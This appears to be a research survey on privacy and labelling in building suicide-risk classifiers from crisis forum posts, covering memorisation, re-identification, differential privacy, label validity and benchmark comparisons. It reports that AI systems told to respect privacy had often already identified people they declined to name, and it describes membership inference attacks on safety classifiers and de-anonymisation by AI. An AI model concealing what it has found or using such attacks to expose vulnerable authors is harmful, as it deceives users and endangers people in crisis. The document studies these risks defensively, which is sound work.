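The author already fits, so the last figure is best read as the expected number of other people who do. There is only about a 9% chance that anyone else fits. The shares could be badly wrong without changing this much. If bereavement were five times as common among these students, the expected number of others would still be below one.

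None of the four details is unusual on its own, and removing names would leave them all in place. Even if they were spread over four posts written months apart, a team that merged each user's posts into one document would bring them together. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) gives the same warning about diaries, which contain more unique details the longer someone keeps them.

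A team could blur the details that matter least to the risk of suicide or self-harm. "I'm 20, on a health course, and Dad died in March" still mentions the bereavement, which a clinician would want to know about. Assuming the same shares for age and bereavement, and that 5% of 20-year-olds are on health courses, about 225 people in a country of 60 million would fit this description.

Even when only one person fits the details in a post, a stranger still needs a source that connects those details to a name. Classmates may already know whose father died in March, and a brother could recognise the author from less. Most of the published tests measure whether an outsider can find one person among thousands. Many people who post in crisis are probably more worried about someone who already knows them, and blurring details protects them much less against that person.

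### Posts that a model remembers

Language models sometimes memorise pieces of their training text and reproduce them when given the words that came before. The risk is greater in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes this to smaller datasets and to developers often training the model on them several times. A few thousand crisis posts would be a small dataset of this kind.

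Most of the evidence comes from medical records. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports a case study of models fine-tuned on clinical data to help with diagnosis. A model prompted with 50 tokens from a record reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the training data about 5% of the time. Across 10,000 patient samples, the models reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information.

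A count like that needs to be compared with the count from a model that wasn't trained on the records, because common names and dates will sometimes come up by chance. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the input text, but the task didn't require them. The team then gave each model the words that preceded a name and checked what it wrote next.

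The smallest Llama model's most likely continuation was the correct name in one case before fine-tuning and one case after. When the team also supplied the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but these covered only 15 different names both before and after. In a looser test, the team sampled many continuations and counted any name that appeared anywhere in the records. The original model produced 719 different names without having seen the records, and the fine-tuned model produced 1,334. Fine-tuning did cause leakage, but far less than the final count alone suggests.

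Names that occurred more often in the records weren't much more likely to leak. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation, so a team can't assume a detail is safe because it appears only once.

Crisis posts from throwaway accounts contain few names, so the greater danger is that a model repeats a distinctive story. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) points out that life events can identify people indirectly, and that small mental-health datasets contain a high proportion of rare details, which models are especially prone to leak. If a fine-tuned assistant told another user about a veterinary nursing student in Calderwick whose father died in March, it would expose the author without naming them.

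A classifier that outputs only "high risk" or "low risk" can't reproduce a post, but it may still reveal whether a post was in its training data. *SoK* (2024), a review of the subject, calls an attempt to find this out a membership inference attack. The attack works because models often respond slightly differently to examples they were trained on. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies it to the kind of classifier AI companies use to screen conversations.

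How much this matters depends on the dataset. An attacker must already have the text to run the test, so learning that a public r/SuicideWatch post was in a collection of such posts reveals almost nothing. But OurDataHelps holds ordinary tweets by people who have attempted suicide. If someone could show that a colleague's cheerful tweets were in the group with past attempts, they would learn of a suicide attempt that the colleague had disclosed only to researchers. Donors may therefore need more protection from this attack than people whose posts a team simply copied.

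### Removing names and rewriting posts

Removing names is quick and every team should do it, but it is weak protection. Wen and Li tested this on synthetic interviews based on 822 real people who had discussed their identities openly on Reddit. They took 143 interviews that at least one AI system had traced to the right person, changed the text in several ways, and reran 12 versions of the systems.

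| Change to the interview | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Remaining names of people, places and organisations masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one system still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. The sample included only interviews that a system had traced before, so the test shows that masking rarely protects someone whose text was already identifiable, not that 85% of people with masked names are identifiable. On the full set of 822, the best systems identified about 48%, and even that figure comes from people with unusually public lives.

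False details worked better, but several systems detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Adding false details also distorts the data. If a team changes a father's death to a grandfather's, a classifier may learn the wrong association with risk, and a clinician who labels the altered post is assessing circumstances that differ from the author's.

Telling the AI systems to respect privacy lowered the average to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where the systems withheld a name, they had already found it, and anyone planning to misuse the data would leave out the instruction.

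Rewriting the whole post can protect its author better if the rewrite preserves the clinically important structure and changes the rest. *Anonpsy* (2026) tests a system that rewrites psychiatric case descriptions this way. In 50 evaluations, people rated the risk of re-identification on a five-point scale, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Ordinary rewrites by a language model averaged 2.8, and the structured rewrites averaged 1.54. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tried to identify the patients, but the scale does at least cover recognition by someone who already knows the patient. Rewriting crisis posts this way would also remove much of the phrasing that makes real posts worth collecting.

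### Controlling who sees the text

Because no edit makes the text safe, a team also has to limit who can read it. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* recommends treating the release of raw text as high-risk and instead sharing code, aggregate statistics and how the data was split into training and test sets. Other researchers can then check the method, but they can't reproduce the results without collecting posts themselves.

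Krishnan and colleagues share post identifiers instead of text, which protects authors who delete their posts but doesn't hide the rest. An identifier leads to the live post and the account that posted it, so the list effectively pairs Reddit accounts with a psychiatrist's severity ratings. Publishing it openly would be worse for authors whose posts are still up than publishing the text with usernames removed.

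Under the access agreement, researchers who want the data must promise not to redistribute it, contact authors, try to identify anyone or use it for anything but research. The agreement sets clear rules and gives researchers a reason not to break them. But it can't stop an approved researcher from looking someone up, and the team would probably never find out.

Deletions will also change the benchmark. Reagle mentions early evidence that people with throwaway accounts routinely delete their posts in advice forums. If people who post when they are most distressed are also the most likely to delete, the remaining posts will be less severe on average, and a classifier tested in 2028 will face a different test from one tested in 2026. Later papers should therefore report how many posts had disappeared.

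Deleting posts may not stop a determined person from identifying who wrote them, either. Reddit has restricted the Pushshift archive, but older copies of Reddit users' comments still circulate, and Lermen and colleagues built one of their experiments from public collections of this kind.

A secure computing environment such as the enclave used by MacAvaney and colleagues gives stronger protection, because the text never leaves it. It also blocks web searches, which the best AI systems relied on for many of their identifications. Even without search, though, Wen and Li found that three openly available models named 15% to 28% of their 822 interviewees from what they had learned in training. Those people had public profiles, so the figure for anonymous forum users should be far lower. The trained model is harder to deal with, because researchers usually want to take it out of the enclave, and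 if it has memorised posts, they leave with it. Staff who review outgoing files can't check a model's internal numbers by reading them, as they can with a table of results.

Teams can avoid sending posts to a commercial AI service by running a model on their own computers, often with only a modest loss of accuracy. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), a local model given instructions but no training examples had a micro-F1 score of 0.75 for recognising emotions linked to depression, compared with 0.80 for a model fine-tuned for the task. (Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before calculating F1.) The researchers then used their system on 469,692 Reddit posts. Even with local processing, the team still has to protect its own copy of those posts.

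### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. Imagine two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains a particular author's data and the other doesn't. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including the author's posts in the training data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The developer achieves this protection by limiting how far each example can shift the model during training and adding random noise to every update.

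Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8. At ε = 2, an author's presence in the training data can make an outcome up to about 7.4 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee. Protection in practice can be much stronger than the guarantee. On the discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced the looser measure of name leakage by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method tested. But training was unstable, and results varied substantially between runs.

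The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Standard software protects one training example at a time, which here means one post. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) uses a suicide-risk dataset of 1,635 posts by only 153 authors, or nearly 11 each. Protecting every post with an ε of 2 gives an author with 11 posts a combined ε of 22, and e^22 is about 3.6 billion. A developer who advertised "ε = 2" would therefore guarantee these authors almost no protection. To protect them, the developer has to limit the total influence of each author's posts on the model.

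Differential privacy would probably ruin a classifier trained on only 153 authors. Noise large enough to hide one person in 153 will also hide much of what the model should learn from the rest. Rare signs of risk would be hardest to learn, and one category in this dataset has just eight positive examples. Differential privacy works better with many thousands of authors, but reaching that number would mean collecting more crisis posts.

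Researchers have tried the technique on this kind of text for years, including depression-related tweets in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models* (2021) and posts used for risk assessment in *Privacy Aware Question-Answering System for Online Mental Health Risk Assessment* (2023). The technique only limits what the trained model might reveal, so it doesn't protect authors if a paper quotes their posts or someone leaks a file containing them.

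### Deletion after training

Suppose the invented author deletes the post the next morning. A team that checks Reddit regularly can delete its own copy too, whether or not the law requires it, but only if it has kept the post's identifier, which also leads back to the author. A team that destroys the identifiers to protect people, as the researchers who collected the Telegram chats did, may no longer be able to tell whose messages to remove. The best compromise is probably to store the identifiers separately, as Benton and colleagues suggest for labels, and let only the one or two people who handle deletions see them.

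Removing a post from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without the post. This is practical for a small classifier. A team could retrain it every few months on the posts that are still online and withdraw the old version. The team can't recall copies that others have downloaded, which is a good reason not to publish a model fine-tuned on crisis posts.

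Developers can't realistically retrain a large assistant because of one post, so they are interested in machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to suppress particular information. Szep and colleagues found that unlearning generally reduced leakage more dependably than differential privacy and took less computation. But they trained the model to suppress one set of names and then measured leakage on different ones. Their result shows that a model can become less likely to reveal names in general, but not that a developer can remove everything the model learned from one author, which is presumably what someone who asks for deletion wants.

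A model trained with strong differential privacy for each author behaves, by definition, almost as it would have if that author had never been in the data, so little of the author's influence is left to remove. A developer can also avoid fine-tuning on crisis posts by giving a general model written instructions and using the posts only for testing. If a post is deleted, the developer can leave it out of the next test.

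Neither approach deals with pretraining. If a web crawl copied the post before the author deleted it, any model trained on that crawl may have learned from it, and the deletion will affect only later crawls.

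## Labelling posts for suicide risk

A research team needs labelled posts to train a classifier, but the label "at risk" can mean several things. For the invented author's 3 a.m. post, it could mean that the post appeared on r/SuicideWatch, that its content could harm readers, that a clinician thinks the author is in danger, or that the author later attempted suicide. A classifier trained on one of these meanings may do badly on the others.

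### What a label can record

Labelling posts by where they appeared takes little effort and is common. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies that predicted people's mental health from their posts. Of these, 25 treated belonging to a community or network as evidence of the condition, and 27 relied on human readers' judgement. Some studies combined methods, but 33 of the 75 accepted their initial evidence without checking it. Labelling by community is more common in research on Reddit, where *Studies of Depression and Anxiety Using Reddit as a Data Source* found that 27 of 36 studies classifying users' mental health drew on mental health subreddits.

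*Reading Between the Signs* (2025) gives an idea of the error this causes. The team used C-SSRS guidelines to label 707 forum posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal", and found no suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 138 of them (about 20%). The opposite error was rarer, with only one suicidal post among 200 that had no such tags and none of a few telltale phrases. On a large forum, though, that rate of 0.5% could still mean a lot of people.

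Moderators use labels for harmful content to judge what a post might do to its readers, which is different from whether its author is at risk. Someone who urges a stranger to die may not be suicidal, and the invented author may be suicidal despite having written nothing harmful. Wang and colleagues combine harm to readers and the author's suicide risk in one scale for their Telegram chats. It runs from no risk through depressive emotion, ideation, behaviour and attempt to "suicide induction or verbal aggression", which accounts for about 11% of the labelled conversations. Because the scale ranks a bully one step above a person who has attempted suicide, it would mislead a moderator deciding whom to help, though it may suit decisions about what to remove.

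A clinician's label is closer to what the second moderator needs, but it is still an opinion about a text. Some researchers instead ask the people who wrote the posts. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues paired 83,292 posts with clinically valid information about the 1,002 users who wrote them.

Only a later attempt or death is an outcome, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the post. Researchers rarely know whether one occurred. Even MacAvaney and colleagues, who worked with donated tweets, had fewer than 100 people with an attempt in each of their tasks. The shortage extends well beyond social media. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* (Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) found 33 machine-learning results on ideation, 27 on attempts and seven on deaths,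 and the seven came from three studies.

Outcomes aren't perfect labels either. If a stranger replies to a post and talks the poster out of a suicide attempt, the outcome label is "no attempt", the same as for someone who was never in danger. A classifier meant to find people who need help should flag the poster who was talked out of an attempt, and a clinician's label might be better for training it to do so.

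### The Maryland dataset

The best-known clinician labels are in the University of Maryland dataset, which Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*. From an archive of public Reddit posts running to August 2015, the team collected 1,556,194 posts by 11,129 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch and had at least ten posts across Reddit. It added the same number of people who had never posted on r/SuicideWatch or any of a list of other mental health forums, but nobody checked that this control group was well. The ten-post minimum also excludes most throwaway accounts, so the invented author would not be in the dataset.

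Annotators read a user's r/SuicideWatch posts, up to five at a time, and chose one of four levels:

- **No risk:** no evidence that the person is at risk of suicide
- **Low:** some factors that could suggest risk, but not much of it
- **Moderate:** signs of a genuine risk of an attempt
- **Severe:** a high risk of an attempt in the near future

The label reflects the highest level of risk the user expressed. If someone wrote that they were going to kill themselves and later wrote that they had decided not to, annotators were instructed to keep the higher level.

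Four volunteer experts independently labelled 245 users. The experts included a suicide prevention coordinator for US veterans and a clinician in emergency psychiatry at a children's hospital. Two received only the four risk levels and relied on their training. The other two also received detailed instructions covering thoughts (such as feeling like a burden), feelings (such as hopelessness or agitation), logistics (such as access to a means of suicide) and context (such as past attempts or isolation).

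The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. The experts averaged 0.812 across all pairs. Shing and colleagues believed this was the first demonstration that clinicians could assess suicide risk consistently from social media posts.

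They also credit the detailed instructions with improving consistency, since the two experts who had them agreed at 0.837 and the two who didn't agreed at 0.768. This is weak evidence because each group had only two people. One of the experts without the instructions agreed with the two who had them at 0.823 and 0.831, almost as well as those two agreed with each other.

Crowd workers, recruited through an online platform, labelled a larger group using the detailed instructions. They had to pass a test of seven clear examples first. Their alpha was only 0.554. For the 245 users whom both groups labelled, the combined judgements compare as follows:

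| Experts' label | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd matched the experts on 123 users, about half. It chose a higher risk level for 84 and a lower one for 38. It rated 96 people as severe, more than twice as many as the experts did, but missed ten of the 44 whom the experts rated as severe. Shing and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed cases when someone will review each case, which is reasonable as long as the reviewers can keep up.

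Even the experts' count of 44 depends on how the team combined their answers. The team used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the most likely true label. When the team applied the model to two pairs of experts separately, it put 78 people in the severe category each time, and 61 of them were the same people. When the model combined the same answers from all four experts, it put only 44 people in that category. So at least 17 people were classed as severe using each pair's answers separately but not using all four experts' answers together.

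The current version has crowd labels for 621 r/SuicideWatch users and expert labels for another 245, according to the University of Maryland. In *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) ran a competition on the crowd-labelled group, treating the crowd's labels as correct in both training and testing. They did this so that the training and test sets would match, and because new crowd labels would be easier to get for future competitions. But the crowd rated 42% of its users (258 of 621) as severe, while the experts rated 18% of theirs that way. A system could therefore win by rating users as severe as often as the crowd did. The university now recommends using the expert labels for final testing.

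### Reading agreement figures

High agreement can come from good instructions, easy posts or the removal of difficult ones. Wang and colleagues had three psychology graduate students label 300 sample conversations. Over three rounds of revising the guidelines, their kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, rose from 0.57 to 0.73. It later reached 0.84 to 0.88. The team settled disagreements by majority vote and discarded conversations with no majority. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because the benchmark leaves out ambiguous conversations that still occur on Telegram.

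In *Reading Between the Signs*, two annotators reached a kappa of 1.00 on 100 posts, but only after meeting to resolve their disagreements. One of them then labelled the rest alone. Krishnan and colleagues are more careful about a similar arrangement. Three psychiatrists independently labelled 20 of their posts, and each pair disagreed on two or three, never by more than one level. One psychiatrist labelled the other 496, and the team says that the check doesn't measure the reliability of the whole set.

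*CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test set for detecting mental health crises, used AI models to look for labelling mistakes. A psychologist reviewed the 131 of 600 test items where the human labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This takes less work than reviewing every item, but it misses mistakes that the annotators and models share. For example, if they all missed an indirect disclosure, it would stay in the benchmark wrongly labelled "no".

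### Risk and protective factors

A single risk level also doesn't show why someone is in danger or what might help. *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts*, by Chancellor, Sumner and colleagues, introduces a more detailed scheme with 11 risk factors, six protective factors and a write-in option. The scheme draws on the system US health authorities use to record the circumstances of violent deaths. Two annotators applied it to 200 posts from r/SuicideWatch.

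At least one risk factor appeared in 164 posts (82%). The most common were social or relationship problems (51%), symptoms or diagnoses of mental illness other than suicidality (49%), and trouble with money or work (24%). More surprisingly, 128 posts (64%) contained a protective factor. Nearly half mentioned supportive people, 29.5% a wish to get better, and 16.5% access to care. A moderator could use this information, because someone who has a therapist but can't face calling needs a different reply from someone with nobody to call, even if a clinician would give both the same risk level.

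Chancellor and colleagues tested labelling agreement on 20 posts, or 40 for the harder items. Agreement was strong on every item except mental illness, the second most common risk factor. The perfect scores for some rare items are weak evidence of reliability. Alcohol dependence, for example, appeared in 5% of the 200 posts, so a sample of 20 would contain about one such post.

The scheme failed on very short posts. Eleven of the 200 had no factor of either kind, and most were only a few words long. In one, the writer said only that they had decided to go ahead. A program that added up risk factors would have scored that post zero, so a team using the scheme should label stated intent separately.

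### Whether the label measures risk

A label has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* describes this as a match between the label a model learns from and the thing the researcher wants to predict. Agreement between experts doesn't establish construct validity, because they could agree on every post and still be wrong about who is in danger.

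There is some evidence that convenient labels fail here. Chancellor and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ernala and colleagues, in which models trained on convenient signs of schizophrenia did poorly when tested on patients with a verified diagnosis. Nobody can run the same check on the Maryland labels, because the team has no health records or outcomes for the people it labelled.

Shing and colleagues acknowledge this but think that imitating clinicians is still worthwhile. They argue that clinicians diagnose most psychiatric conditions by recognising patterns, and that outcome data have limits too. Two older studies followed thousands of psychiatric inpatients and still couldn't predict which individuals would die by suicide, partly because so few did. But clinicians' judgements of suicide risk don't reliably predict what patients will do, and a model that copied those judgements perfectly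 would be just as unreliable. Zirikly and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 studies which found that prediction of suicidal thoughts and behaviour had not improved in 50 years.

Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, suggest testing a measure in several ways instead of relying on one score. A measure has prospective validity if it predicts something that happens later, and content validity if it covers the full range of ways people express a problem. Content validity matters because a classifier can score well overall while missing an expression that is rare in the test set. In their study of crisis counselling conversations, mentions of lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety were typical of conversations that ended with emergency services intervening. An intervention is a real event, so it is a better check than another reader's opinion. But it is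 also a decision by the crisis service, and someone who mentions the police may already be in contact with them.

### Example: three posts under two schemes

*RSD-15K* (2025), a Reddit dataset, has four labels adapted from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). "Attempt" covers any mention of a previous attempt, whether or not the author is suicidal now. "Behavior" covers preparation and self-harm, and "Ideation" covers passive and active thoughts. "Indicator", despite its name, is for posts that show no risk, including those that deny suicidal intent or express worry about someone else.

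| Post | *RSD-15K* | Maryland levels |
|---|---|---|
| "Lost my save file again, I'm going to kill myself lol. Who's on tomorrow?" | Indicator | No risk |
| "I'm not going to do anything. I'd just be relieved if I didn't wake up." | Ideation or Indicator | Low or moderate |
| "My friend tried to end her life last year and she's gone quiet tonight. What do I say?" | Indicator | No risk |

A joke is easy to label if the annotator recognises it, and context helps. Wang and colleagues describe one message that looked alarming by itself, but experts judged it low risk after a friend's reply showed that the message's author had just lost a game.

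The second post is hard to label under both schemes. It expresses a passive wish to be dead, which *RSD-15K* labels Ideation, but it also denies any intent to act, which could make it an Indicator. The Maryland annotator has to guess how likely an attempt is. If the author added "I tried once, ten years ago," *RSD-15K* would move the post to Attempt, its most serious category. On the Maryland scale, the old attempt would be one piece of context and might not change the level. *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) also uses the Attempt label for any past attempt, however old, so in both datasets someone celebrating ten years of recovery would get the same label as someone who had made an attempt that night.

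The schemes agree on the third post, but both labels describe its author, so a moderator relying on them could miss the danger to the friend. *CRADLE Bench* also leaves descriptions of other people unlabelled. A label based on the forum would count the worried author as suicidal. In the 2019 competition, some false alarms came from people asking for advice about a friend or relative. A separate label for "worried about someone else" would deal with both the missed risk and the false alarms.

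These differences make it risky to merge datasets. One team in the competition added posts from ReachOut, which also had four levels, and its results got slightly worse. Zirikly and colleagues point out that the two datasets had different labelling guidelines, so their levels may not correspond.

### The people who read the posts

Labellers have to read these posts, often for hours at a time. Most of the evidence about the effects comes from researchers who interview or observe people in distress. *Conducting qualitative research on acute mental health inpatient wards* cites findings of anxiety, isolation, emotional upset and intense fatigue among researchers. Labelling may be more like transcribing interviews, and *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* notes that transcribers can be affected too. It adds that the risk is greater for researchers with personal experience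 of the subject. But people who have been suicidal may also be the best at recognising an indirect disclosure.

The type of text also affects how distressing the work is. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) cites researchers who had worked with both suicide notes and coroners' reports and found the notes emotionally heavier. Crisis posts are personal and direct, like the notes. They may be harder to read in one respect, because the author could still be alive and the annotator usually can't reply.

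Several papers describe safeguards for people who work with distressing material. Krishnan and colleagues allowed raters to pause or stop a session. Wang and colleagues arranged consultations for annotators before, during and after the work. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal* (2026) describes a Russian project that pointed annotators to well-being tests and expected them to stop if their results got worse. The study of inpatient wards recommends regular supervision and peer debriefing, in which colleagues discuss how the work is affecting them. *Coping with Emotionally Challenging Research* offers templates for a written well-being plan and recommends independent supervisors who specialise in secondary trauma, the distress that can come from exposure to other people's trauma.

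Annotators should also be able to skip a post without explaining why. The team should then pass skipped posts to someone else, because dropping them would gradually remove the most distressing posts from the dataset.

Limits on daily work may matter more than any of this. *RSD-15K* gives a figure of 500 items a day per annotator. Chancellor and colleagues' raters took one to three minutes per post, so 500 posts would take them 8 to 25 hours. The *RSD-15K* labels are simpler, but labelling 500 posts in a normal working day still leaves less than a minute for each, which lowers the quality of the labels and is probably bad for the annotator.

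Crowd workers have the least protection. A worker paid by the task loses money by taking a break, and may have no colleague to talk to after reading the posts. Shing and colleagues' discussion of ethics covers the people who wrote the posts but not the people paid to read them.

Language models could take over some of the reading. Wang and colleagues had 17 models label 11,189 conversations and kept a label only when it received at least two-thirds of the weighted vote, which happened for 64% of the conversations. If a team used models this way and sent only the remaining posts to annotators, the annotators would read far fewer posts, but a larger share would be ambiguous ones that take the longest to judge.

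## Training and testing a classifier

A team can train a classifier on labelled posts or use zero-shot prompting, which means giving a general model written instructions but no labelled examples. If prompting works about as well as training, the team needs crisis posts mainly for testing, and a few hundred may be enough. If training works much better, the team has a practical reason to collect thousands.

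### How training works

In *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, Zuromski, Low and colleagues (2024) built a classifier for RallyPoint, a social network with nearly two million users that serves American military personnel and veterans. The team started with about 5.3 million public posts. Few mentioned suicidal thoughts, so labelling posts at random would have wasted most of the labellers' time. The team instead wrote rough rules, such as looking for words linked to suicide or hopelessness and ruling out advertisements. Software combined the rules to estimate how likely each post was to mention suicidal thoughts, and people labelled the most likely posts first.

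A post counted as positive only if its author explicitly described their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, past or present. The labellers' codebook included a list of military slang and an instruction to ignore suicide bombings. After removing duplicates, the team had 7,967 labelled posts. The team also wrote 230 suicidal posts and 252 harmless ones to add to the training data.

The simplest classifiers count words. A method called TF-IDF gives a word a high weight in a post if the word is frequent there but rare in the whole collection. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then estimates how much each word raises or lowers the probability of the positive label. These models need little computing power but mostly ignore context. For example, a word-counting model will treat the invented sentences "This job is too much, I want out" and "This life is too much, I want out" as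 nearly the same because they differ by only one word.

The team's best classifier used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that had already learned general English by filling in missing words. In fine-tuning, the model processes a labelled post and estimates the probability that it is suicidal. The training program compares this probability with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It usually goes through the whole set of posts a few times. Because suicidal posts were so rare, a model could have kept its errors low by labelling every post as not suicidal, so Zuromski and colleagues tested ways of making mistakes on suicidal posts count for more. Their final model also used information about the post and its author, including the author's tags and reputation score on the site.

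The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.96 and a precision of 0.64. It missed 16 suicidal posts in the test set, which implies that it found about 91 and wrongly flagged about 51 others. Most of the missed posts were ambiguous even to a human reader. All 16 of the false alarms that the team examined mentioned risk factors such as depression, or used words related to suicide.

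### Separating training posts from test posts

A model can do well on its training posts by memorising them, so a team has to test it on posts it hasn't seen. Teams usually split their posts into three sets: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final score. Zuromski and colleagues put all of a user's posts in the same set and removed posts written by the researchers from the test set.

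Splitting the data by author matters because people repeat themselves. Shelat and colleagues measured this in 1,635 posts by 153 authors, which clinicians had labelled for 24 risk and protective factors. If an author's other posts showed one of the rarest factors, the odds that any given post showed it were 6.2 times as high, compared with only 1.1 times for the most common factors. A model tested on new posts by familiar authors can therefore score well on rare factors partly by identifying the author.

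Small test sets also make it easy to mistake chance variation for improvement. When Shelat and colleagues trained the same model three times, changing only the random starting point, its macro F1 was 0.518, 0.596 and 0.613. Choosing the cutoffs for a positive answer on the same posts used for scoring inflated the result by 0.068. The team tried 31 widely used techniques for improving a classifier, and only five reliably helped. A reported gain of 0.05 from a single run on a dataset of this size may not be a real improvement.

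Prompted models also need to be tested on posts that were not in their pretraining text, which may include public posts. Krishnan and colleagues collected their posts in May 2026, so the older models they tested are unlikely to have been trained on them.

### Prompting and training on the same posts

In September 2026, Krishnan and colleagues published *Beyond the Flag*, the most direct comparison so far. They tested three kinds of system on their 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch: prompted general models, classifiers trained on the posts, and moderation services that companies use to screen text for harmful content. Each system had to sort the posts into four levels based on the Columbia scale. A psychiatrist had labelled 127 posts Indicator (no clear personal risk), 54 Ideation, 123 Behavior and 212 Attempt, which also covered people who seemed about to act.

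The team tested the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the posts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

| System | Macro F1 | Severity agreement | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5, prompted | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.789 |
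| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.748 |
| MentalBERT, trained | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.818 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression, trained | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.858 |
| OpenAI moderation, best version | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.860 |

Severity agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of posts the psychiatrist put at level *i* and the system at level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Labeling an Attempt post as an Indicator is a three-level mistake, so it counts nine times as much as a one-level mistake.

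The best prompted model clearly beat the moderation service on macro F1, with a 95% interval of 0.519 to 0.599 compared with 0.354 to 0.439. The service's main problem was rating too many posts as Attempt, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. The prompted model's lead over MentalBERT is less certain because their intervals overlap (MentalBERT's was 0.446 to 0.528). GPT-4o-mini was almost level with MentalBERT, and Gemma 3n, a small open model, scored only 0.456 with the same prompt.

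High-risk F1 measures how well a system separates the two upper levels from the two lower ones. It reverses much of the ranking, putting the moderation service first and simple word counting second. But 335 of the 516 posts belong to the upper levels, so a program that called every post high-risk would score 0.787, better than GPT-4o-mini or Claude Fable 5. The measure is therefore of little help to a team that only wants to know which r/SuicideWatch posts are most serious.

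Ideation was the hardest level for every kind of system, and no F1 score for it was above 0.324. The word-counting classifiers never predicted it. They had only about 43 examples of it to learn from in each round, and a passive wish to be dead is hard to distinguish from general distress in a single post.

The study has serious limits as a comparison of prompting and training. The same psychiatrist wrote the rubric and the prompt, then labelled all the posts. Because he labelled the posts last, he couldn't have adjusted the rubric or prompt to fit the labels, but the prompted models still had the advantage of instructions from the person whose labels they were tested against. The trained classifiers had to learn his standards from a few hundred examples.

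The training was also weak. Krishnan and colleagues lacked the hardware to fine-tune MentalBERT fully, so they left it unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on its output. A fully fine-tuned model might have done better, or might have overfitted such a small dataset. The result shows that a good prompt can beat light training on about 400 posts, but it may not hold for a team with 10,000 labelled posts.

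Krishnan and colleagues credit the prompt's clinical definitions for the advantage over moderation services, but they didn't run the same models with a vague prompt, so the study can't show how much the details helped. Three versions of the clinical prompt, tested on one Google model, differed by only about 0.02 in macro F1, so the exact wording of a detailed prompt may matter little.

### What a few real posts can add

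The team also tried few-shot prompting, which puts labelled examples in the prompt. It set aside 64 posts as examples and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 452. Macro F1 hardly changed, from 0.555 with no examples to 0.567 with 64. Severity agreement improved more, from 0.698 to 0.769, and most of that gain came with the first 32 examples. The examples seem to have helped the model to rank posts by severity, but not to identify the rarest level any better.

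Wang and colleagues found that three expert-checked examples per risk level increased precision for nearly every model on their Telegram chats, so the models raised fewer false alarms.

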